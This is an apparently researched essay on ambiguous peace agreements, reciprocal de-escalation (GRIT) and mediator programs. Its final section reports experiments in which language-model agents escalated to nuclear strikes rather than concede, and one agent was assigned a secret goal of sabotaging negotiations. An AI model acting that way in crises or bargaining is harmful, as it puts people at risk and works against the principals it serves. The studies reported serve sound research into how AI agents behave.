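| July 1998 to November 1999 | Unionists refuse to form a government with Sinn Féin until the IRA starts to disarm |
| December 1999 | The parties form a government with no disarmament yet |
| February 2000 | The British government suspends it after ten weeks |
| May 2000 | The IRA promises to put its weapons "beyond use", and the government returns |
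| July to November 2001 | Trimble resigns as first minister, and London twice suspends the institutions for a day to gain time. The IRA begins to disarm in October, and Trimble returns |
| October 2002 | London suspends the institutions again after allegations of IRA spying at the seat of government |
| September 2005 | International monitors report that the IRA has disarmed |
| May 2007 | Sinn Féin and the Democratic Unionists, Trimble's hardline rivals, form a government |

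The power-sharing government operated for a little over two and a half of the nine years after the referendum. The Irish Times column described the ambiguity as a trap that had caught both parties. Trimble had persuaded unionists to back the agreement on the understanding that the IRA would disarm, while Sinn Féin had told republicans that it involved no surrender. Each party had publicly committed itself to its own favourable reading, which made compromise harder in 1999 than it might have been in 1998.

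Politicians often responded with more ambiguity. Days before the first suspension, The Independent wrote that the only faint hope of avoiding it was "some fresh ambiguity", perhaps unprecedented language from the IRA. The phrase "beyond use" was one such ambiguity, since weapons could be beyond use without anyone having handed them to the British. No phrase ended the dispute, because unionists wanted to know that the guns were gone. Independent inspectors eventually gave them that assurance after watching the IRA dispose of the weapons.

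The delay weakened the moderates who had signed the agreement. In the election of November 2003, the Democratic Unionists overtook Trimble's party, and Sinn Féin overtook the more moderate nationalists.

These crises had other causes besides the weapons clause. Republicans also complained that London was slow to withdraw troops and reform the police, and the longest suspension began with a spying allegation. A stricter clause might well have prevented any agreement, since Sinn Féin would hardly have accepted disarmament as a condition of entering government, and many unionists would have rejected a text that openly made it optional.

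Opinions on the result differ sharply. Dingley (2005), in *Constructive Ambiguity and the Peace Process in Northern Ireland*, calls the agreement an exercise in surrendering to terrorism. An opinion article in The Royal Gazette argues that the fall in violence that followed vindicated the vagueness about weapons. *Cooking the Fudge* (2009), which studies how the parties implemented the agreement up to 2007, concludes that ambiguity helped political progress but not relations between the communities. That seems the fairest judgement, since the suspensions did harm but the war did not resume.

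The agreement was also ambiguous about national identity, but this caused much less trouble for almost two decades because people could think of themselves as British or Irish without anyone having to rule on it. Brexit changed this by requiring somebody to decide where goods would face customs checks. *The Belfast 'Good Friday' Agreement and Unconstructive Ambiguity* (Whitten, 2020) describes how the British government and the European Union then cited the 1998 agreement to support opposite positions.

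### The drought that the treaty left out

Israel and Jordan specified how much water each would get in an ordinary year. The water annex in USIP's *Treaty of Peace Between the State of Israel and the Hashemite Kingdom* (1994) commits Israel to transfer 20 million cubic metres to Jordan each summer, and another 10 million outside the summer until a desalination plant is ready. The treaty is much vaguer about a further 50 million. The two countries would "cooperate in finding sources" for it, but the annex does not specify where the water would come from or who would pay.

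That gap caused trouble within three years. Water talks between Jordanian officials and the Israeli minister Ariel Sharon ended in deadlock, and Jordan's crown prince cancelled a meeting with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, Netanyahu and King Hussein then agreed that Israel would provide half the water immediately and the rest after three years, once storage was ready.

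The annex also has no rule for drought. In March 1999, after one of the driest winters on record, Israel's water commissioner told his Jordanian counterpart that Israel would cut its supply to Jordan by 40%. According to JTA, the meeting lasted five minutes before the Jordanian left in a rage. The Los Angeles Times' *Water Shortage Creates Tension for Israel, Arabs* puts the proposed cut at half of the year's 72 million cubic yards. That total is about 55 million cubic metres, the sum of the annex's 20 million and 10 million and the later deal's 25 million.

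Israeli officials were imposing a 40% cut on their own farmers and thought Jordan should share the hardship. Jordan's water minister answered that his country was also suffering from the drought and had fewer resources. The annex arguably supports Jordan's position. Israel pumps a fixed amount from the Yarmouk and Jordan gets the rest, so a shortage there falls on Jordan. In the summer transfer from the Jordan River, it is Jordan that receives a fixed amount, so by the same logic a shortage should fall on Israel.

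JTA put droughts in the region at about one every four years, though The Independent reported that nobody had expected such a serious one. If each year independently has a one in four chance of drought, the chance of at least one in the treaty's first five years was 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. That is above the two-thirds limit in the earlier example, so parties who judged the odds correctly would have had reason in 1994 to deal with drought.

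They may have left it out on purpose. Fischhendler found that some of the treaty's ambiguities gave the parties leeway to adjust the allocation in a future crisis without renegotiating. His second study, *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008), examines what happened when the parties came to use that leeway. When political and hydrological conditions are unstable, he argues, clarifying a vague clause is no longer only a question about water and becomes much harder. The difficulty doesn't rise steadily. Once the disagreement passes a threshold, it can turn into a conflict very quickly, so it is important to watch for early signs.

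The events of 1999 fit that description. King Abdullah had inherited the throne only weeks before, and Israeli water was one of the few benefits that Jordanians had seen from the peace. Within days Jordan's cabinet had held a special session, and its parliament had rejected a motion to cancel the whole treaty. An American water expert joined the talks. By 23 April the two governments had settled their dispute over the ambiguous number, but they did not announce how much water Israel would supply, according to JTA (1999).

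The agreement lasted. Munther Haddadin, who drafted the annex for Jordan, reports in *The Jordan River Basin* (2014) that it remained "almost intact" despite cold relations after 1999, although Israel was supplying only 25 million of the extra 50 million cubic metres. He has a reason to think well of the agreement, but his account of continued deliveries is plausible. Clear terms don't guarantee durability either. In 2021 Israel agreed to provide another 50 million cubic metres a year, and The National's *Israeli water supplies to Jordan drop by half amid tension over Gaza* (2026) reports that this more recent deal expired without renewal in late 2025. The older supply under the vaguer treaty continued.

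### Whether vague agreements last

The evidence on whether vague agreements generally break down more often than clear ones consists mostly of case histories, which writers tend to choose because something dramatic happened. Fischhendler wrote in 2008 that no empirical study had examined whether constructive ambiguity can become destructive, and his own study covers a single treaty.

Comparing only signed agreements would also mislead, because negotiators resort to vagueness in the hardest disputes. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 such disputes. If negotiators insist on clear terms, 20 end in agreement and 16 of those agreements last. If they accept vague terms, 60 end in agreement and 30 last. Clear agreements last more often, at 80% against 50%, but vague terms produce almost twice as many lasting agreements. They also produce 30 collapses instead of 4, and a collapse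 may leave the parties angrier than if they had never agreed. A real study would therefore need to count failed negotiations too.

The cases suggest that vagueness is dangerous in clauses that require action. "Very sorry", "acknowledges" and "rightful" all describe the past or somebody's status, so the parties could disagree about them indefinitely. But the clauses on IRA weapons and the extra water for Jordan were supposed to set out what people had to do, and when the time came to act, they had no agreed instruction.

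### Tests for a drafter

Before leaving a gap, a drafter should ask whether it can stay open for years. Gaps about blame or status often can, but a gap in a clause with a deadline will last only until the deadline, and one that depends on the weather only until the weather changes.

The drafter should also list everyone who has to act on the clause soon, such as an official who must open a valve or a commander who must withdraw troops. If two of them could read it and do incompatible things, the parties need to agree on an instruction, even if they keep the vague language in the preamble. Israel and Jordan could have kept "rightful allocation" and added that in a drought both would take the same percentage cut. (Software that carries out an agreement is an extreme case, because it can't act on an instruction with two meanings.)

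It also matters who will interpret the clause. The water annex set up a joint committee with three members from each country, and the Program on Negotiation credits this cooperative approach with much of the agreement's long life. But the annex has no procedure for breaking a tie vote, and the 1999 dispute went to ministers and the Americans. An independent interpreter could also provide political cover, as an arbitrator does, if the parties name one before they know which of them will need that cover.

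Finally, the drafter should ask whether time favours one reading. Leaving a term undefined usually helps whoever already holds what is in dispute. In an interim agreement of 1995, Israel recognised Palestinian water rights but postponed defining them until talks on a permanent settlement, which have never succeeded. Meanwhile, Israel kept using nearly 80% of the water in the aquifer it shares with the Palestinians under the West Bank. Fischhendler and colleagues report that the Palestinians resolved not to repeat such wording, and that a draft from the Camp David talks of 2000 was more explicit. The weaker side may still prefer a vague promise to none, but it should not expect delay to improve the terms.

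President Donald Trump's plan for Gaza, which led to a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas in October 2025, leaves two questions open, only one of which can wait. It provides for "placing weapons permanently beyond use through an agreed process of decommissioning", which echoes the language used in Northern Ireland. It also refers to "a credible pathway to Palestinian self-determination and statehood", for which conditions "may finally be in place" once Gaza is being rebuilt and the Palestinian Authority has reformed.

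| Test | Hamas's weapons | Palestinian statehood |
|---|---|---|
| Can the gap stay open for years? | No, because Israel's withdrawal depends on disarmament | Yes, because the plan sets no date |
| Does anyone have to act on it soon? | Hamas, the Israeli army and an international force | The Palestinian Authority has to reform, but nobody has to grant a state |
| Who interprets it? | Israel's army, the international force, the guarantors and the United States agree the milestones for withdrawal | The plan names nobody |
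| Does time favour one reading? | Hamas keeps its weapons, and Israel keeps the territory it holds | Israel's, since there is no state in the meantime |

The weapons clause fails the first two tests badly. In its reply to the plan on 3 October, Hamas accepted the release of the hostages and a handover of Gaza's administration but did not mention disarming, while Netanyahu told Israelis that Hamas would disarm one way or another. That was enough for a ceasefire and an exchange of prisoners, which both sides might have refused if they had first had to settle disarmament. But governments considering sending troops had to know whether their soldiers would supervise a handover of weapons or fight for one. When Washington announced the plan's second phase in January 2026, Hamas was still armed and Israeli forces still held about half of Gaza.

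A better clause would specify which weapons Hamas gives up at each stage, who verifies the handover, and how far Israel withdraws in return. If the parties could not agree on that in October, they could at least have chosen an inspector both would believe. Hamas has no part in setting the milestones for withdrawal, so it has little reason to trust a finding that it hasn't met them.

The statehood clause can stay vague for longer. Arab governments could cite the word "statehood" when they supported the plan, and Netanyahu could cite the conditions attached to it when he told Israelis that he still opposed a Palestinian state. But Israel can keep building settlements in the West Bank in the meantime, and each one leaves less land for a Palestinian state.

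## Reducing tension in small reciprocal steps

If two governments aren't both willing to sign even a vaguely worded agreement, one of them can still start to reduce the tension by itself. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it *Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension reduction*, or GRIT, and described it as an arms race in reverse. One side takes a small conciliatory step and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other side does, the next step is larger.

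### Osgood's procedure

Suppose countries A and B each have 20 artillery batteries along their border. A announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension. It then announces the first step, moving two batteries 50 kilometres back on 1 April. It invites B to respond however it likes, but will move the batteries even if B doesn't respond. It says where the batteries are going, so that B can check.

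A moves the batteries on 1 April even if the two countries have quarrelled about something else in the meantime. It keeps the other 18 in place and makes clear that it will use them if B attacks. If B pulls back some guns or makes another gesture, A moves four batteries next time. If B does nothing, A keeps taking small steps for a while but doesn't enlarge them.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes several further rules from Osgood's book. The steps should vary in kind and place, and include cultural, scientific and economic ones. The opponent should not be able to predict a step before its announcement. The party taking the steps also has to be sincere, because Osgood thought allies and enemies would soon notice if it was not.

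### Why a volunteered step costs less face

B had not demanded that A move the two batteries, so A has not obeyed anyone by moving them. If B had demanded this on 20 March, the same move on 1 April would have looked like surrender. Osgood's rule about unpredictability helps, since B is unlikely to demand a step it doesn't expect.

Observers also learn less about A's resolve. Suppose again that they think A is 30% likely to be weak, and that 50% of weak parties and 40% of tough ones would volunteer a small step. Seeing one raises their estimate that A is weak to only about 35%, compared with 79% after a concession in open bargaining. Tough parties can risk such a step because they keep most of their guns and can stop when they like.

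B saves face too. It can pull back some guns without giving in to A, because A has only invited a response and B chooses what it will be.

### Tests with game players

Psychologists have tested the scheme with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player game in which each player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test in 1968. *Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) describes a version in which players could ask to inspect each other's weapons or launch a surprise attack. When real players faced each other, they tended to use the inspections to deceive. Some attacked out of fear, even when they had almost no chance of success.

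Other players faced a stooge who either matched their moves or followed a conciliatory plan. Both approaches were markedly effective at getting players to disarm, so the conciliatory plan's success doesn't show that it is better than matching.

Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, more directly compared GRIT with matching. They had 32 individuals and 32 groups play 30 rounds against one of four programmed strategies, with about 16 opponents for each strategy. The GRIT program stated its general aim, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when an opponent exploited it. Another program made deceitful announcements, a third silently copied the opponent's last move (*tit-for-tat*), and the fourth cooperated half the time.

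GRIT produced more cooperation than any other program, from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated consistently without announcing it, and by the end they produced similar levels of cooperation. But the tit-for-tat program could not communicate, so GRIT's earlier advantage may have come from the announcements alone.

*Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* (Patchen, 1987) reviewed laboratory work and studies of relations between countries. It found that the generally effective policy was to reciprocate, and to use unilateral initiatives when both sides were stuck in competition. This suggests that GRIT is most useful for starting cooperation. However, the experiments measured how much players cooperated and did not measure whether anyone thought less of them for cooperating.

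### The Kennedy experiment

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

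The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence the Kennedy experiment. By autumn it was stalling. Etzioni argues that this was because hopes for further measures had risen higher than Washington wanted, West Germany was objecting bitterly, and an election year was approaching. Moscow had also begun to offer its own initiatives. Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the process.

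Kennedy wasn't deliberately testing Osgood's scheme, GRIT. His adviser McGeorge Bundy said that he heard of GRIT only many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The two countries had also been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the missile crisis had given both leaders a strong reason to want one. The Belfer Center credits Kennedy's testing halt with leading directly to the treaty. The halt may well have helped, but the steps required little sacrifice, since neither side closed off its later options and both could go on testing underground.

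### How large the first step should be

A step that requires little sacrifice does little to reassure an opponent who doubts the party's motives. Andrew Kydd explains reassurance through *costly signals*, which are steps that a sincere party would be willing to take, but that would require too great a sacrifice from a party planning to exploit the other side's trust.

Suppose that being trusted is worth 20 to a sincere party and 8 to an exploiter.

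| Cost of the first step | Sincere party | Exploiter | What the opponent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Takes it and gains 15 | Takes it and gains 3 | Nothing |
| 12 | Takes it and gains 8 | Refuses, because it would lose 4 | Whether the party is sincere |
| 25 | Refuses | Refuses | Nothing |

Only a step that costs between 8 and 20 separates the two. This seems to conflict with Osgood's advice to start small, but according to the Belfer Center's summary of his scheme, each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet "large and indisputable enough" to convince the adversary.

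One way to reconcile them is to build up to the large sacrifice. A could give up 1, then 2, then 9. An exploiter might take the first two steps but not the third, since 9 is more than the 8 it would gain from being trusted. A sincere party gives up 12 in all and gains 20. The early steps don't prove that A is sincere, but they let A find out whether B will respond at all while risking little. If B ignores the first two, A has lost 3 instead of 12. Until A has taken the third step, B should keep its own responses small and not expose itself to attack.

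The increase matters because three steps with a loss of 4 each would also add up to 12, but an exploiter that had already taken two would willingly lose another 4 to gain 8.

A party can also choose a step that only an honest party can take without losing much. Suppose A lets inspectors into its bases. If A has nothing to hide, it might lose 1 unit of payoff. If it is hiding weapons that it means to use later, it might lose 10 units when the inspectors find them. An exploiter would refuse the inspections, so a small step is enough to show sincerity.

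Experiments also support letting trust grow separately from cooperation. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Dependence*, Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues let players choose how much to entrust to a partner as well as whether to cooperate. In some of the six studies, players cooperated about 95% of the time, more than in similar games where they couldn't choose how much to entrust.

### Concessions that an opponent can turn into weapons

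A concession large enough to show sincerity may also help the opponent in a later fight, as the Golan Heights could. Buzard and Horne model this danger as a game in which countries can exchange concessions and then, over a long series of rounds, each choose whether to trust or fight. Patient countries can keep the peace because they value its future benefits, while impatient ones would rather exploit the other side's trust at once.

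In their numerical example, only one country in five is patient. Patient countries can identify each other by exchanging concessions that can't be used as weapons, provided they value the next round at least 53% as much as the present one. If the recipient can spend the concession on its military, the minimum rises to 79%. Two countries that want peace and value the next round at 60% would therefore make peace in the first case but not in the second.

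A party can reduce the danger by making a concession that costs it a lot but is of little use to the recipient. Buzard and Horne's example is expensive pageantry for a visiting dignitary. A mediator could avoid this waste by ensuring that only parties willing to keep the peace receive concessions. But such a mediator would need the power to enforce delivery and the complete trust of both sides, which Buzard and Horne admit is unlikely in most disputes.

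For GRIT, this means that opening a trade office is usually a better early step than handing over a hill.

### The dispute over Gorbachev

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of unilateral steps in the 1980s, and scholars disagree about whether they show GRIT working. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes his first major step, a halt to Soviet nuclear tests that began on 6 August 1985. It was to last until 1 January, or longer if the United States also stopped. He renewed it several times and kept it up for about 19 months, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time.

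President Ronald Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and "don't have any more to do". Soviet weapons development had slowed by then, while the United States was midway through a large modernisation programme. In Kydd's terms, the step seemed to give up so little that even an exploiter would take it. Many American officials also remembered that Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly resumed three years later.

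The announcement made things worse. Gorbachev wrote privately to Reagan only a day before going public, which convinced officials in Washington that he wanted publicity. They hurried to publish their own offer to let Soviet experts observe a test in Nevada, which the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed as a distraction.

Bidgood and Revill think the halt still helped revive discussion of limits on testing, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older test treaties in 1990.

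Gorbachev's later concessions were much larger. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Kydd argues that such large concessions persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. Sceptics reply that the Soviet economy could no longer support such a large army, so Gorbachev was retreating rather than carrying out a strategy.

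Both can be true, since a government may have to save money and also want others to trust it. But the record supports Kydd's theory better than Osgood's. Osgood expected each side to reciprocate the other's steps, but for years Moscow took most of them. Events fit his theory better in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw many of its short-range nuclear weapons and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. By then, however, the two governments were no longer enemies in the way they had been.

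### Combining flexibility with firmness

Critics of GRIT worry that a conciliatory party invites exploitation, which is why Osgood wanted it to keep the means to retaliate. *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining* (Danilovic and Clare, 2021) examines how both sides bargained in international crises from 1918 to 2015. When both combined firmness with flexibility, they tended to settle peacefully without one-sided concessions. Firmness alone gave no substantial advantage, and war was most likely when both sides relied on it.

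States that expect to settle may be more flexible to begin with, so flexibility may not explain all of the difference. But the result counts against the idea that a party protects itself best by never changing its position.

A party that retaliates should probably do so in proportion. Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976), in *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, had 60 women play against a simulated opponent that they could fine ten points. The opponent retaliated by taking 0, 5, 10 or 20 points and later made honest promises to cooperate. At first, players cooperated more with an opponent that had taken ten points than with one that had taken five or twenty.

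### When the other side calls it a trick, sees weakness or does nothing

Bidgood and Revill recommend discussing an initiative privately with the opponent before announcing it, so that it looks less like a publicity stunt. A few weeks' private notice still leaves the initiating party free to choose the step, though it seems to go against Osgood's rule that steps should be unpredictable. They also advise taking steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and showing publicly that the party has carried them out whether or not anyone reciprocates.

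A party is more likely to be seen as weak if it keeps taking steps without an answer. After A's first step, observers thought A was 35% likely to be weak. If 80% of weak parties but only 30% of tough ones would take another step after being ignored, a second step raises the estimate to about 59%. B then has reason to wait for a third. Following Osgood's advice to persist therefore damages A's reputation more as time passes, and enlarging the steps to attract attention would make the damage worse.

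A party can limit this damage by setting an end date when it announces the step, as Gorbachev did with his testing halt. It can then let the step expire without breaking a promise, or extend it without giving up anything new. It should also ask its opponent privately why there has been no response, since the opponent may be unable to match that step but willing to offer something else.

A conciliatory step can be useful even if the other side doesn't reciprocate. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill, Dmitry Stefanovich argues that Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which has since ended, somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. Rabia Akhtar writes there that unilateral steps by India and Pakistan have mainly bought time and made each country more predictable during periods of uncertainty, even when they didn't lead to an agreement.

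## Whether AI agents yield, and how a mediator could be built in

An AI agent is a program that takes actions for a principal. The principal may have a reputation to protect, even though the program has no pride, and anyone who bargains with the agent repeatedly can learn how easily it gives way. Many agents now run on large language models, which learn from human writing and may pick up the human habit of treating a concession as a sign of weakness.

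### Crisis games in which no model conceded

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers through simulated crises, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models announced their intentions and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

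Eight of the options were concessions, the mildest of them a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of all choices.

Reputation appears often in the models' written reasoning. In a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Payne suggests that training may make models more inclined to escalate than to give in, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

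The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side that got far enough ahead won. A model that conceded therefore lost ground unless its opponent did something even milder, and got nothing in return. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was hardly any settlement range.

The prompts also stressed credibility. In one scenario, three allies were watching, and "backing down or appearing weak" would make them reconsider their security commitments. The models also had none of the usual ways to save face, because they could communicate only through declared intentions and public statements, with no private channel or mediator. A more informative experiment would include terms that both sides prefer to war and add a mediator to half the games.

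Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding, and newer models have since replaced the three models tested. But one result bears on reputation. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. It lost all four of these games because the other models had learned that they could safely escalate. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight.

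### How much depends on the instructions

Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can make it much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, played all eight nations. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the score by up to 48%. However, the study did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a low score could mean that an agent avoided pointless fights, as its principal would want, or that it gave everything away.

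Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models and found that the language they reason in can affect their decisions. In a scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, compared with 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger test of eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models had the option of recommending no escalation, and Gemini chose it 58% of the time. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. But a model can decline to escalate without conceding anything, and each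 scenario was a single question with no opponent to bargain with.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to ordinary bargaining. It tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. Five agents negotiated the terms of a project, and a deal needed four votes. One agent had a secret goal of making the talks fail. In the main setting, two of the other four were told to bargain hard, and they often refused terms that were better for them than no deal. Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of such offers and Grok's rejected 81%.

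Other agents gave away too much. GPT-5.4-Mini agents running without step-by-step reasoning reached agreement in almost every game, but in 68% of those agreements at least one agent accepted terms worse than no deal. A designer therefore has to guard against agents that yield too readily as well as those that won't yield.

Sarker and colleagues then had the agents score how trustworthy each counterpart had been in earlier games. The agents soon identified the saboteur, but having the scores did not significantly increase agreement. When the prompts also explained how to use the scores, Grok's agreement rate rose by as much as 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5%. Gemini benefited less. The scores measured good faith, not resolve, but the result suggests that an agent may not use a face-saving option unless its instructions explain when it should.

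### Handing the move to a program

Instructing an agent to be conciliatory is risky if the other side's agent is not. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a kind of mediator that can make each side's concession depend on the other's. Besides carrying messages or proposing terms, as a diplomatic mediator does, it can make moves for the players. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) explain in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that players choose whether to hand over their move. The mediator has no power over anyone who stays out. It can be software, so "mediator program" is a convenient name for it.

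Suppose A and B must each either yield or stand firm. If both yield, each gets 3. If only one stands firm, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both stand firm, they fight and each gets 0. Without a mediator program, one equilibrium is for each side to stand firm half the time. Each then gets 2 on average, and they fight in a quarter of their disputes.

The next version of the game adds a program with two published rules. If both parties delegate to it, it yields for both. If only one delegates, it stands firm for that one. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

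| | B yields | B stands firm | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| A stands firm | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to delegate, A gets 3 by delegating too. If A stays out, it gets at most 1, because the program will stand firm for B. The same is true for B, so both delegating is an equilibrium, which Monderer and Tennenholtz call a *mediated equilibrium*. Neither side has to yield first or risk being the only one to yield.

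The program has to stand firm against outsiders, even when this leaves its own client worse off. Suppose it could observe the outsider's move, as in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), and protected a lone delegator by yielding whenever the outsider stood firm. Its client would get 1 instead of 0. But the outsider would get 4, more than the 3 it would get by delegating, so both parties would have a reason to stay out. Hörner and colleagues' mediator similarly had to let some fights happen to keep the parties honest.

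According to Ivanov and colleagues, Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that such a program always exists for symmetric games, in which the players are in identical positions. The program achieves the highest total payoff, and delegating to it is an equilibrium. Most real disputes are not symmetric, so the proof does not cover them.

The program also needs sole control of the move. If A could delegate and still act for itself, it would let the program yield on B's behalf and then stand firm itself. In a dispute over money, the parties could put it in an account that only the program can pay out from. Both should be able to read the program's rules first, because its threat to stand firm deters only a party that knows about it.

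### Committing before the other side delegates

B can defeat the program by committing itself early. Suppose B binds itself to stand firm before A has decided what to do, and proves this to A. A would then get 0 by delegating and 1 by yielding, so A yields and B gets 4.

Schelling's union officials used the same tactic when they persuaded their members to expect $2. Software could make this easier, because B's owner can write an unconditional refusal into the agent's code and show the code to A. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) describes games in which the players are programs and a third party can reveal their code before they act. Tennenholtz also studied such games.

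Who wins depends on the order of moves. If A has already delegated and can't take its move back when B commits to standing firm, the program will stand firm for A, so B gets 0 and would have done better to delegate. Each side therefore has a reason to hurry. If both rush to commit to standing firm, they end up in the fight the program was supposed to prevent.

A sponsor with money could remove the advantage of committing early. It could promise to pay 2 to anyone who delegates and then meets an opponent that stays out and stands firm. Against a committed B, A would then get 2 by delegating and only 1 by yielding, so A would delegate and B would get 0. B therefore does better to delegate too, and when both delegate, the sponsor pays nothing. According to *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, Monderer and Tennenholtz showed in separate work that a mediator can use similar promises to make playing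 a given equilibrium each player's best choice whatever the others do. The mediator has to pay only if someone departs from the equilibrium. The parties would have to believe that the sponsor could and would pay.

Suppose that yielding alone also means a loss of face worth 2, so that the party that yields gets −1 instead of 1. A would then rather fight than give in to a committed B, so B gains nothing by committing. Without the program, though, each side would do better to stand firm whatever the other did, and both would get 0. The program is therefore most valuable, and hardest to defeat by an early commitment, when both sides badly want to avoid being the only one to yield. This assumes that delegating to the program doesn't itself look weak.

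### A rule adopted before any dispute

Deciding to delegate during a dispute can look weak, because a party that dreads a fight has more reason to delegate. A standing rule that both sides adopt before any dispute arises removes this signal.

Suppose an online marketplace requires every agent trading there to send disputes about late deliveries to the same mediator program. As before, 30% of the parties are weak. Weak and tough parties both always follow the rule, so an observer who sees a party send a dispute to the mediator still thinks it is 30% likely to be weak.

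A voluntary rule reveals more about a party's type, because weak parties are more likely to join. If 90% of weak parties and 60% of tough ones sign up, the share of members who are weak rises to about 39%. That is still far below the 79% that observers would infer from a concession in open bargaining. Signing up also reveals less when the rule covers many kinds of dispute, because a tough party may join to lower its legal bills.

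A standing rule also prevents early commitments, because both parties have delegated before any dispute arises. They must not be able to leave once a dispute begins, or a party that expects to win by standing firm will leave. The marketplace could let members leave at any time but still apply the rule to disputes that began before they left.

Observers can still infer a party's resolve from its terms if the program gives better terms to parties that seem able to hold out longer. A program that uses only the contract and the delivery records avoids this, but it may drive away tough parties that could get more by fighting, unless access to the marketplace is worth more to them than winning those disputes.

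### Tests with learning agents and language models

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator program together with agents that learned by trial and error. The agents played versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player is tempted to let the others contribute to something that benefits everyone. When the researchers trained the mediator only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate their moves to it. Some did better alone, and others exploited those that had delegated. The researchers fixed this by also requiring the mediator to make delegation worthwhile for each agent. The mediator could achieve more when agents had to delegate for several moves at a time.

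Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say *CoopEval* is the first study to give language-model agents a mediator of this kind. They tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Without help, the models consistently made the selfish choice. They compared four ways to encourage cooperation: repeated play with the same partner, a visible record of each player's past behaviour, a mediator, and contracts in which players promise each other payments. Mediators and contracts worked best among the capable models. Cooperation through repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing.

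These results are encouraging because the models played to maximise their own payoffs and did not need to be told to be kind. Casella and colleagues found that human players often rejected the computer mediator's proposals. Delegation also avoids this problem, because an agent that has handed over its move has no proposal to reject.

But the four games don't test the weakness in the worked example. In each, a player that committed early to the selfish choice would end up worse off than if everyone cooperated. The tests also treat a mediator and a visible record as separate mechanisms, so they don't show whether observers would think less of an agent that yielded through a mediator. Ivanov and colleagues' experiments don't show this either. A direct test would let some agents yield openly and others yield through a mediator, then measure how hard their next opponents bargained.

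### Packages and staged steps

Package deals are easy to use in software because a program can compare far more combinations than a human negotiator can. In Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, each deal covered five issues with four options per issue, giving 1,024 possible packages. Every game had at least one package that suited all four honest parties, and they had enough votes to pass it without the saboteur. Yet in the main setting, without trust scores, Gemini's agents reached a deal in only 47% of games and Grok's in 41.5%. Some good packages failed because an honest agent expected the saboteur to block them and voted no as well.

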